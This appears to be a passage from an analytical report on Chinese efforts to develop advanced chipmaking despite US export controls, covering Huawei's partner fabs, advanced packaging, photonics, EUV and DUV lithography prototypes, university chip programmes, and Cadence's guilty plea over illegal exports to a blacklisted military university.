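Huawei gets development capacity differently, by sending its own engineers into companies it supports and using the Shenzhen chipmaker PengXinWei as a base for chip development and pilot production. PengXinWei is also on the Entity List, so it can't offer the easier foreign access that Nikkei Asia's sources describe in Wuhan. Huawei probably gains influence over the schedule and more secrecy than it would have on a line that competitors also use.

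PengXinWei's work seems to have become more ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* cites an older presentation in which the US Semiconductor Industry Association said the plant specialised in image sensors and radio chips. The association may have had incomplete information, or Huawei may have changed the plan. The plant's trouble with yields at 14 nm makes it as awkward a place to test designs as to test machines.

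The engineer teams are better documented. In late 2024, industry managers told Nikkei Asia that Huawei had hired hundreds of people with experience at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA, and was sending them to production partners across China to attend technical meetings and advise on production problems. The table combines that account with Nikkei Asia's later reporting on Huawei-linked chipmakers. Nearly all of the information comes from unnamed sources, and Huawei and most of the partners didn't respond to requests for comment.

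| Company | Huawei's contribution | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | A team from its chip-design arm, from 2022 | A workable alternative to TSMC's AI-chip packaging, at about a tenth of the peak capacity |
| SiEn, Qingdao | A special team for about two years | Two more plants and trial production at 14 nm; aims for 7 nm |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | "Strategic support" | DRAM technology similar to that of Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker; exploring HBM |
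| Hua Hong, Shanghai | Some technical support | Moving from older chips into advanced ones |
| Guangmao, Dongguan | Backing, together with the city government | Founded in late 2023; aims to go below 10 nm |

The strongest result is in packaging, which one executive called easier than advanced chip manufacturing. SiEn's trial production improves on its previous chips, but a trial at 14 nm can come years before yields are high enough to be profitable.

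An experienced engineer also solves part of the transfer problem. The person who developed a recipe remembers the settings that failed, which the written recipe leaves out, and can guess why a different machine isn't working properly. That knowledge still helps when the partner's equipment comes from another maker, but it helps less when the partner has no suitable machine.

### What joint papers and patents add

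Papers can show that two organisations work together, and good ones give dimensions and measurements. At the 2022 VLSI Symposium, one of the main chip-technology conferences, researchers from Huawei and the Institute of Microelectronics, a state lab in Beijing, presented an experimental vertical transistor for stacked DRAM, with a ring-shaped oxide channel and a critical dimension below 50 nm. They measured a current of 32.8 microamps per micrometre of width and found that the transistor worked at up to 120°C. BIS had already blacklisted Huawei but had not yet listed the institute. The result shows that the partners could make working devices, but they were still far from making a memory chip, which needs billions of transistors.

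YMTC's parent company has worked with the same institute on flash memory that performs calculations inside the memory array, which saves moving data to a processor. *一种基于 3D NAND 存储器的存算一体架构及其系统技术协同优化仿真* (郑, 刘 and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small change to the way flash makers cut the electrical line at the base of the cells. In its simulations, a chip running the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model (124 million parameters), produced 20 tokens (word fragments) a second. One author listed both the institute and the company as employers. Because the results are simulated, they don't show that YMTC ran wafers on the institute's line. By 2025 both organisations were on the Entity List.

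Patents are weaker evidence of what happens on a line. CXMT and the Beijing Superstring Academy of Memory Technology, a state-backed research institute, have filed joint US patent applications for DRAM cells with vertical transistors whose gates surround the channel. A vertical transistor takes up less of the chip's surface, which would let CXMT increase density without shrinking every printed feature. An applicant has to explain how to make an invention, but doesn't have to produce a working wafer or state a yield. The filings show that CXMT and the academy share ownership of the ideas, but not who made any prototypes or where.

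### Packaging

Many state labs avoid the lithography problem by working on technologies other than smaller transistors. The most useful of these for AI processors is advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they behave almost like one.

Shorter wires are the reason. 任 (2024), in *TSV制造与组装工艺及应用*, slides from a packaging research company, gives two relations for a wire of length L:

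τ = RC ∝ L²

P = fCV² ∝ L

The delay τ in a wire is its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with length. The power depends on the capacitance, the signal frequency and the voltage. Halving a wire's length therefore cuts its delay to a quarter and its power to half. Packagers shorten the path by etching holes through the silicon and filling them with metal. 任 presents a Samsung comparison in which memory stacked this way used half the energy of an older stacked package, carried eight times as much data and took up 35 per cent less space. In May 2026 Huawei proposed a "τ law", a plan for making chips faster by reducing such delays instead of shrinking transistors.

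Packaging also helps a chipmaker with poor yields. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an 8 cm² processor would yield about 9 per cent. If the processor were split into four 2 cm² pieces, 55 per cent of the pieces would work, and the packager could discard the bad ones before assembly. Even if each piece had a 2 per cent chance of failing during bonding, about half the silicon would end up in working products.

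Jiangcheng Laboratory built its 12-inch packaging line by refitting a former LED factory, which took half the time a new building would have. The lab says it has trialled nearly 30 high-performance chips and earned more than 1.995 billion yuan (about $280 million) in research income in five years, according to Yicai. It hasn't published a list of who paid.

Xingchen, the company the lab set up in 2021, opened the second phase on 30 September 2026. *国内首条3D先进封装量产线在武汉通线* (谢 and 王, 2026) reports that the company expects to process 20,000 wafers a month by early 2027 and to handle 40 to 50 chip designs at once. The two phases cost more than 7 billion yuan. Xingchen still calls the site a pilot platform, but 20,000 wafers a month is a factory's output. The line will also offer "risk production", in which customers order saleable chips before the process has passed all its tests. These customers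 would avoid most of the transfer problem, because the trial line and the production line are in the same place.

Hubei Daily reports that leading chip designers from outside the region, which it doesn't name, have already brought AI chips to Wuhan to validate them for volume production. In November 2026, Jiangcheng also opened a centre that offers packaging start-ups research space and trial production, according to Shanghai Securities News's *江城芯动力创新港在武汉揭牌* (2026).

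These techniques can support advanced logic chips but not replace them. Two 7 nm chips in one package have more transistors than one, but each transistor is as large and uses as much power as before. Stacked chips also trap heat. The packager still needs good processors, so the line in Wuhan can make SMIC's supply go further but can't replace it.

### Light and power

Photonic chips are easier to make without the best scanners because the channels that carry light must be fairly wide. The infrared light used in communications has a wavelength of about 1,550 nm, and a silicon channel that guides it is typically around 450 nm wide. A DUV scanner can print lines a tenth as wide. Makers still need very smooth channel walls and good alignment, so there is plenty of development work for a pilot line.

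The CHIPX line in Wuxi, JFS Laboratory's silicon-photonics lines and a silicon-photonics pilot line that Hubei Daily reports is in use in Wuhan can all make chips for optical data links. These links carry data between processors with less loss than long copper wires, so they help logic chips in much the same way as packaging does. Photonics and packaging are also merging. In August 2026 Jiangsu province started setting up a company-led laboratory for putting optical and electronic chips in one package, with facilities for pilot verification, according to 紫牛新闻's *总投入超5亿元……江苏新增3个集成电路重点实验室* (2026).

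Some researchers want to calculate with light. Light could take over part of an AI processor's work, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, while electronics would still store data and control the system. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which runs CHIPX, opened a separate photonic computing laboratory in June 2026. Its director said that fundamental scientific problems stood in the way of the technology's theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*). Running more wafers on a pilot line can't solve those problems.

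JFS's gallium nitride and silicon carbide lines serve a different market, making chips that control electrical power rather than process data. Nikkei Asia reports that China sees an advantage in these chips partly because they face fewer American restrictions. They can reduce the power wasted in an AI data centre, but they don't relieve a shortage of processors.

The laboratory has also moved into chips less closely related to the controlled ones. In August 2026 it completed a full trial run of a chip for reading DNA, and the electrical results met its targets, according to TMTPost's *九峰山实验室攻克高通量生物芯片核心技术* (2026). JFS has helped start more than 70 companies, by 虎嗅网's count. The lab looks like a productive industrial lab whose main work has little to do with getting around the controls on advanced logic chips.

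### Transistors a few atoms thick

Only one of these alternatives is meant to replace the advanced silicon logic chip. As silicon transistors shrink, they leak more current when switched off. A channel a few atoms thick leaks less because the gate controls all of it. Yuanjiwei, a Chinese start-up, has a trial line for transistors with channels this thin on 200 mm wafers. According to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026), it already makes 500 nm chips to customers' designs and has released an early version of the design kit that customers need. It plans to reach 90 nm by the end of 2026, 28 nm in 2027 and the equivalent of 5 nm by 2029, all without EUV.

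Silicon took about 27 years to go from 500 nm to 5 nm. Yuanjiwei can move faster because it can buy machines and copy methods that didn't exist in the 1990s. But it also faces problems that silicon makers solved long ago, such as growing a flawless film across a whole wafer and attaching metal contacts to such a thin film. Shanghai's science commission, 上海市科委, reports progress on another problem, making an insulator of single-crystal aluminium oxide to separate the gate from the channel.

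A thinner channel lets engineers shorten the gate, but it doesn't help a scanner print the wires that connect transistors. Yuanjiwei plans to do without EUV, so if it wants wires as dense as those on a 5 nm silicon chip, it will need the same repeated DUV patterning as SMIC, with the same costs. "Equivalent to 5 nm" may mean similar speed or power use at a lower density, which would be valuable but wouldn't be the same product.

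Silicon is also still improving. At the VLSI Symposium in June 2026, Samsung presented stacked transistors of opposite types, with three thin silicon sheets in the channel and gates repeating every 42 nm, according to the symposium's *2026年度 VLSI技术与电路研讨会的技术要点* (2026). That is also a research device, but Samsung can develop it on its own lines with EUV scanners, and Yuanjiwei has to catch up with what silicon can do in 2029.

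## State institutes and the attempt to build lithography machines

Samsung can develop its stacked transistors with EUV scanners because ASML sells the scanners to customers in South Korea. ASML has never sold one to anyone in China. A Chinese lab with a good American etcher can run a chipmaker's wafers on it, but no Chinese lab can offer a blacklisted firm access to an EUV scanner. Chinese firms can use EUV only if someone in China builds the machine, and the government has given much of that work to state research institutes.

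An EUV machine is far harder to copy than an etcher. It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, which mainly forecasts AI.

Chinese researchers have another way to print very fine lines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes the Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. A lab could use it to make a few experimental transistors, but drawing every line on a wafer takes far too long for a factory.

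### What each part has to do

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Each hit turns a droplet into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the rate at 50,000 shots a second and the plasma's temperature at 200,000°C. The light source has to be powerful enough to expose wafers quickly, keep every pulse at nearly the same strength, and keep splashes of tin off the mirror that collects the light.

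Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of it. After ten mirrors and the mask, which is itself a mirror, about 2 per cent of the light is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If each surface reflected 60 per cent, less than a fifth as much light would reach the wafer. The mirrors' shape must also be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, or the pattern blurs. Zeiss, the German company that makes them for ASML, needs months to produce one.

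The wafer sits on a moving stage. A scanner lights only a narrow strip at a time, and the mask and wafer move through the light in sync, according to the trade site All About Industries. Because the mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer. A wafer moving at half a metre a second covers one nanometre in two billionths of a second, so there is very little room for timing errors.

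The control system measures where the wafer is, how flat it is and how much light it has received, and corrects the other parts as they warm up and drift. This takes millions of lines of code. All the parts also have to work at once, so if the source, mirrors, stage and controls were each available 90 per cent of the time and failed independently, the whole machine would be available only 66 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent each, it would be available 92 per cent.

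### From a light source to a factory machine

News of a Chinese "EUV breakthrough" can refer to any of four stages. A **light source** produces EUV light, perhaps on a laboratory bench. A **prototype** sends the light through a full set of optics to where the wafer sits. A **test machine** prints patterns accurately enough to make some working chips. A **production machine** does this continuously for months, at a speed and yield that let a factory make money.

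ASML took nearly two decades to get through these stages. It built its first working prototype in 2001. It sent its first two demonstration machines to shared research centres, imec in Leuven and the one in Albany. In 2008 AMD and IBM used the Albany machine to print one layer of wiring on a working test chip. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019, 11 years after the test chip.

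### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year and was testing it. The machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The central claims come from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. Other unnamed sources supported parts of the account, such as Huawei's role. Reuters also used patent filings, government policy documents and auction listings, which support the wider story of a Chinese lithography effort but can't show that this machine works. The article doesn't give the power of the light source or the width of any line the machine has printed. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to requests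 for comment.

The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the article's heavy use of unnamed sources but, as Asia Times noted, did not deny that the laboratory exists. This is weak confirmation at best, because a party newspaper might avoid the subject whether or not the machine works.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's, using parts from older ASML machines and the second-hand market. The sources thought the project would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge. The prototype shows that the team can assemble a machine, but because it depends on used foreign parts, it doesn't show that Chinese suppliers could make the parts for more machines.

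ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. After failing to match that size, the Shenzhen team made its machine many times larger to get more power, and it now fills nearly an entire factory floor. The size hardly matters for an experiment, but it would matter in chip production because cleanroom space is expensive and a larger machine is harder to keep still and aligned.

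On the public evidence, the EUV machine in Shenzhen is still a prototype. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), an August review of Chinese toolmakers' plans, described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips. Engineers could still have run simpler tests, since they can expose a few lines in resist on a blank wafer long before they can make a chip, which needs dozens of aligned layers. But no confirmed report of a test exposure in Shenzhen had appeared by early December 2026.

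Earlier rumours were much more optimistic. In 2025, All About Industries repeated a claim that Huawei would start test production with an EUV machine in the third quarter of that year and mass production in 2026, but no reports since then support it.

### The two optics institutes and Huawei

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, in north-eastern China, worked on the prototype's optical system. One of Reuters' sources said the institute made the machine operational by getting the EUV light into that system, but that the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers have struggled to get optics comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. The institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as does the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. BIS blacklisted both in January 2025, so their value to the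 project lies in their own research, and neither is useful to other firms as an unlisted buyer of American equipment.

The Shanghai institute's best-documented contribution is its work on light sources. Lin Nan, who had worked on them at ASML, joined the institute in 2021, and Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. In a published experiment, the team fired a solid-state laser at tin and turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. A Dutch research centre had reached 3.2 per cent in a comparable experiment in 2019, and Asia Times gives 5.5 per cent as the commercial standard. To make the same amount of light as a source at that standard, a source at 3.42 per cent needs a laser about 1.6 times as powerful.

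ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers, but solid-state lasers suit Chinese developers because Chinese industry already makes and uses many of them, and because they avoid some of the patents on ASML's method. Conversion efficiency can be measured one pulse at a time, but a scanner needs a steady stream of them. The laser in Lin's experiment could deliver up to 0.6 joules a pulse. Repeating that 50,000 times a second would take a sustained 30 kilowatts of laser power, and the pulses would have to keep hitting tiny moving droplets.

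It isn't clear how much of this work went into the Shenzhen machine. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin was connected with the laboratory, and Lin moved to Beihang University in October 2025. Chinese media have also reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology has a source of about 100 watts that heats the tin with an electric discharge as well as a laser. Analysts think this design would be hard to scale to the power a scanner needs. It is usually used to inspect masks and test resists.

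The government runs the EUV project, but Reuters' sources say Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei is an obvious choice for this role because it designs chips, supports chipmakers and sells phones and AI processors. It therefore has a use for the machine and some influence over the companies that would have to test it.

Huawei had said little about EUV in public until October 2026, when Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV technology. According to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), there is still no public timetable. Yu's statement makes it hard to dismiss the whole effort as a rumour, but he didn't confirm the details about Shenzhen.

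### The 15-watt source in Shanghai

The most specific published figures come from a start-up, Langdao Silex, which showed a prototype EUV source in Shanghai in October 2026. Langdao grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company's product page lists an output above 15 watts, a 1,000-watt drive laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the model on display may not have been the one on the page. Langdao also says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese.

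According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), ASML was already using 250-watt light sources in 2018. Its current sources produce close to 600 watts, about 40 times as much as Langdao's.

The difference in power translates directly into exposure time. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres. With a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, each exposure takes about 21 joules of light. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the source's light reaches the wafer after the mirrors and other losses:

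time = 21 J / (0.005 × source power)

A 600-watt source would need 7 seconds per exposure, a 250-watt source about 17 seconds, and a 15-watt source 280 seconds. A scanner with the 15-watt source could therefore make at most about 300 exposures a day. That would be enough for research, but a factory's DUV scanner can make 200 in an hour.

Even this comparison may make Langdao's source look stronger than it is, because its 15-watt figure may measure light near the plasma, while ASML's figures measure light delivered to the scanner. Langdao reports a conversion efficiency above 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts. The mirror that collects the light usually loses more than half of it, which would leave less than 10 watts. If the efficiency is well above 2 per cent, 15 watts after the mirror is plausible.

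Staff at the exhibition estimated that the light source alone, not a complete scanner, was three to five years from mass production. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. At the present ratio of laser power to EUV light, matching a 250-watt source would take a laser of about 17 kilowatts, and matching a 600-watt source would take one of about 40 kilowatts. The reported 100 hours of operation is respectable for a prototype but far short of what a factory needs.

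Langdao calls this model a low-power source. Its first customers may well be makers of inspection machines, which need much less light than scanners. Langdao is also developing a higher-power model that, according to HardverFokusz.hu, is past the proof-of-principle stage.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is sceptical of such announcements. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn says the South Korean company Esol could make much the same claims about its own EUV inspection source, and even say it had printed a pattern, without this meaning much for commercial chip production. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can attract money by publicising prototypes. Neither argument shows that Langdao's figures are wrong.

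### Chinese DUV machines

China is further along with DUV than with EUV. DUV light passes through air and glass, so these machines do not need a tin plasma or mirrors in a vacuum. Their lenses, stages and controls are still very difficult to make. Successful Chinese DUV machines would make SMIC less dependent on ASML, but they would not let SMIC print finer patterns than it can now.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that came out of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. According to heise online's *7 nanometers*, the machine should print 28 nm chips with single exposures and chips down to 7 nm with repeated exposures. A year later, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), citing the Financial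 Times, reported trials both at SMIC and on Huawei's own lines, where engineers were still using simpler chips while they refined the machine.

Production of a Chinese immersion machine began by July 2026. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based mainly on one unnamed person, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna had delivered its first five by the end of July, and they were entering trials in chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

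The Financial Times later reported a higher target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, so the two targets are probably for the same programme. The target may have risen, or the higher figure may include prototypes.

ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. Five Chinese machines would be less than 4 per cent of that, and 12 would be about 9 per cent. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, enough for about 170 machines, compared with 20 from China. Those 20 would still matter to Chinese chipmakers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so 20 would be nearly half the annual average. The Chinese machines' value would depend on how many good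 wafers each could process.

Aishengna has published nothing about its operations, so outsiders can't compare its machine's speed or alignment with ASML's. Alignment is especially important for 7 nm chips, which need repeated exposures of the same layer. The source in The Straits Times said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

The lenses are a weak point, as the mirrors are for EUV. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources thought the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market, which would hardly supply enough for hundreds of machines. Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*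 (Stanciuc, 2026), Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan says Huawei is acting as project manager because a prototype achieves nothing unless thousands of suppliers and customers work together.

SMEE's history explains why the trials at SMIC are important. SMEE, founded in 2002, built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has had almost no commercial sales of that machine. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had verified Chinese scanners but no chipmaker had dared to run one in its fab. SMEE has sold machines mainly for packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. SMEE reportedly said in 2026 that its own 28 nm immersion machine was in the last stage of customer trials. TrendForce traces this statement to a post on a Chinese finance site.

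Placed on the four stages, the Chinese efforts look like this:

| Effort | Furthest stage reported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao's EUV source, 15 watts | Light source | Company specifications |
| Harbin's EUV source, about 100 watts | Light source | Chinese media |
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Prototype | Unnamed people with knowledge of the project |
| Yuliangsheng and Aishengna DUV machines | Test machine, on trial in factories | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
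| SMEE's 28 nm DUV machine | Test machine, if the reported statement is accurate | Post on a finance website |
| SMEE's packaging machines | Production, for packaging only | Sales to customers |

### How long the remaining stages could take

People who expect fast progress can point out that outsiders have often underestimated it. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. If Reuters' sources are right, the Shenzhen team already had a prototype. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks a Chinese EUV source is feasible and says the only question is when, since China isn't starting from zero.

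The AI Futures Project also argues that Chinese engineers can skip some of ASML's mistakes, such as trying xenon before settling on tin for its light source. It points to China's main state chip fund, which has $48 billion to invest in its third phase and names lithography as a target. It also expects that Chinese chipmakers could eventually want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers bought only tens. It adds that AI could speed up the software and simulation work, although physical experiments would still take time. Researchers at Tsinghua are working on a different light source based on a particle accelerator, but that work is at an early stage.

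The same study nevertheless projects a long wait, based on a comparison of China's machines with ASML's at the same stage of development. If the Shenzhen prototype is comparable to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, China would begin making 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines between 2037 and 2039. ASML's customers began doing so in 2020. A second method, based on when each industry began serious work, gives 2038 to 2044. For large-scale use of DUV machines at 7 nm, the two methods give a combined range of 2032 to 2038.

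Such dates depend heavily on which ASML machine the Chinese one resembles. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, and if that is the better match, the same arithmetic gives 2044. If the Shenzhen team instead makes its first working chip between 2028 and 2030, and then needs half the 11 years that passed between the Albany test chip and commercial production, Chinese factories would start using EUV commercially between about 2033 and 2036. This is earlier than the study's range, but it assumes that the insiders' dates hold and that China can do the longest part of the work twice as fast as ASML did.

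The DUV deliveries are weak evidence against the study, because it forecasts large-scale commercial production at 7 nm and the delivered machines are still on trial with simpler chips. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* nevertheless treats them as an embarrassment for the study, which had appeared only a month before. The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right, since making many machines that can handle 28 nm is easier than running them profitably at 7 nm. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

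Reliability is harder to speed up than invention, because engineers have to run a machine for long periods to find out what fails. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that a handful of the first DUV machines is no substitute for machines that keep up their yield, alignment and speed over thousands of wafers. ASML worked on reliability with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. SMIC has less experience, and low yields could make faults in a scanner harder to trace. An EUV machine would also need suitable resist, which Chinese suppliers have barely begun to work on. They have less than 1 per cent of the market even for DUV resists.

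SMIC also has little commercial reason to use a Chinese scanner where it can use one from ASML, which gives better yields and processes wafers faster. If the US Congress passed the MATCH Act and ASML could no longer sell or service machines in China, SMIC would lose output at first, but it would have a much stronger reason to run Aishengna's machines every day and help fix them.

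## Universities as a source of people, research and design software

China's lithography project employs thousands of engineers, and only a few of them learned the work at ASML. Most of the rest have to come from Chinese universities. A blacklisted firm can also use a university's research, and it may try to share the foreign instruments, chips and design software that the university has bought. Export controls cover these goods but barely affect the hiring of graduates or the reading of published papers. US prosecutors have documented one large case in which a university obtained such goods illegally.

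### New chip schools

At least ten universities set up semiconductor schools in 2023 and 2024, according to Nikkei Asia. Two of them, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Harbin Institute of Technology, are on the Entity List. Harbin's school is at its Shenzhen branch. The schools teach subjects including design software, chipmaking equipment and advanced production. An August 2023 plan by the central government's industry and finance ministries supports chip schools at selected universities and calls for higher enrolment, as quoted by 观研报告网 (2025), a Chinese market research site.

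The ten schools may add less new teaching than one might expect, because a university can create a school by renaming and merging existing departments. A Chinese bachelor's degree normally takes four years, so the first undergraduates to enter a school founded in 2023 will finish in 2027. Nikkei Asia doesn't report how many students the schools admit or who hires them, so the number of schools can't be used to estimate how many engineers SMIC or Naura will gain.

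Peking University's guide for 2025 applicants lists 52 doctoral supervisors in its School of Integrated Circuits. Eighteen work on very small electronic devices, and ten work on design software and computing systems.

Universities also steer students towards Chinese suppliers. Peking University describes a four-day careers trip on which 18 graduate students visited Nanjing and Shanghai. At a national centre for design software in Nanjing, they heard about student contests, shared courses and a practice design process that uses Chinese software. *参与高等职业教育人才培养年度报告（2024）*, a report by the software company Empyrean (华大九天), describes the company's work with vocational colleges. This training is useful to Huawei, which can't renew its American software licences. Engineers tend to prefer the programs they learned on, and graduates who already know Empyrean's software need less retraining.

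Pay probably helps recruitment. *Over Half of China's Fresh Graduates Last Year Earned Up to USD835* (Lin, 2025) reports that semiconductor jobs were among the best paid for China's 2024 graduates. Nearly 58 per cent of all graduates that year started on less than 6,000 yuan (about $835) a month.

A new graduate can't replace an engineer with ten years' experience raising yields at TSMC, which is why Huawei hired hundreds of people who had worked at foreign companies. Graduates are most useful to a firm that already has senior engineers to train them. A university with a full 12-inch line, such as Zhejiang University, can give students some production experience before they start work.

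### Research that anyone can read

China publishes far more chip research than any other country. Its authors accounted for 44 per cent of the world's semiconductor papers in 2024, according to *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. In a Georgetown University count reported by Asia Times, Chinese scholars published 160,852 papers between 2018 and 2023, compared with 71,688 from the United States. American papers were cited more often, an average of 17.6 times against 14.8 for Chinese papers.

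Blacklisted firms can read the research universities publish, since US export rules don't restrict results once they are public. A good paper can help a chipmaker choose a material or transistor design, or avoid repeating a failed experiment, but it rarely includes the machine settings needed to make a product.

Chinese authors have published more semiconductor papers than American ones since 2011, according to the National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025). But SMIC is still well behind TSMC in chip manufacturing, so China's lead in papers is weak evidence of how advanced its factories are.

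Private research for a company can help more directly, because the university works on the company's own problem and doesn't have to publish the results. Fudan University signed a strategic cooperation agreement with the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics in July 2025, two months before BIS blacklisted the company, according to the research firm Kharon. The agreement is evidence of a close relationship, but it doesn't show what the university has supplied.

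### How far foreign collaboration has fallen

In 2018, 26.6 per cent of papers by Chinese authors involved international collaboration, according to an analysis by the publisher Springer Nature. Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, a reprint of a 2024 news story in the journal Nature, reports that between 2018 and 2023 the share fell by 7.2. If the fall is in percentage points, 19.4 per cent of the papers in 2023 still had a foreign co-author. Nikkei Asia cites the same analysis but mistakenly reports that the share fell to 7.2 per cent.

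Another count based on data from the same analytics company, Clarivate, supports that reading. Times Higher Education's *Is China turning away from international research collaboration?* (2024) puts the share at 20 per cent in 2023, down from 27.4 per cent in 2018.

The number of joint papers rose over those five years from about 110,000 to 147,000, according to Springer Nature, although it dipped in 2022. Their share fell because Chinese authors nearly doubled their total output. Work with Americans accounts for most of the decline. The share of Chinese papers with a US co-author dropped by 6.4 percentage points between 2017 and 2023.

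In both 2023 and 2024, 17 per cent of Chinese papers on chip research had a foreign co-author. China and the United States remain each other's most frequent partners in the field. The total number of their joint papers rose from 25,530 at the end of 2023 to nearly 27,000 a year later, which implies up to about 1,500 in 2024. The average since 2002 had been about 1,160 a year. Collaboration doesn't appear to have collapsed, though some of the increase may come from updates to the database.

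The trend is worse in some neighbouring fields. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Age of Disentangled Research?* finds a steep drop in joint US-Chinese papers in materials science, the source of many new chip films and resists. With fewer joint projects, Chinese researchers have fewer chances to use a foreign partner's instruments or learn unpublished techniques. Global Neighbours (2025) adds that papers by mixed Chinese and foreign teams have traditionally been very good.

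### The Cadence case

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before manufacture. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, one of the main American suppliers, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by supplying a Chinese military university. The company admitted the facts of the case, so they are much better established than most of the evidence about Chinese labs.

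The customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS blacklisted NUDT in February 2015 for using American chips in supercomputers that BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the "Central South CAD Center", which some employees knew was another name for NUDT. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

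The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, lists 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million, including design hardware, software and ready-made circuit designs. Cadence employees installed the hardware on NUDT's campus, and university staff downloaded the software. Twenty-two of the 56 exports were loans of hardware, which needed a licence just as sales did. Many of the items were lightly controlled, and an ordinary Chinese university could generally have bought them without a licence, so NUDT needed the false name mainly because it was on the Entity List.

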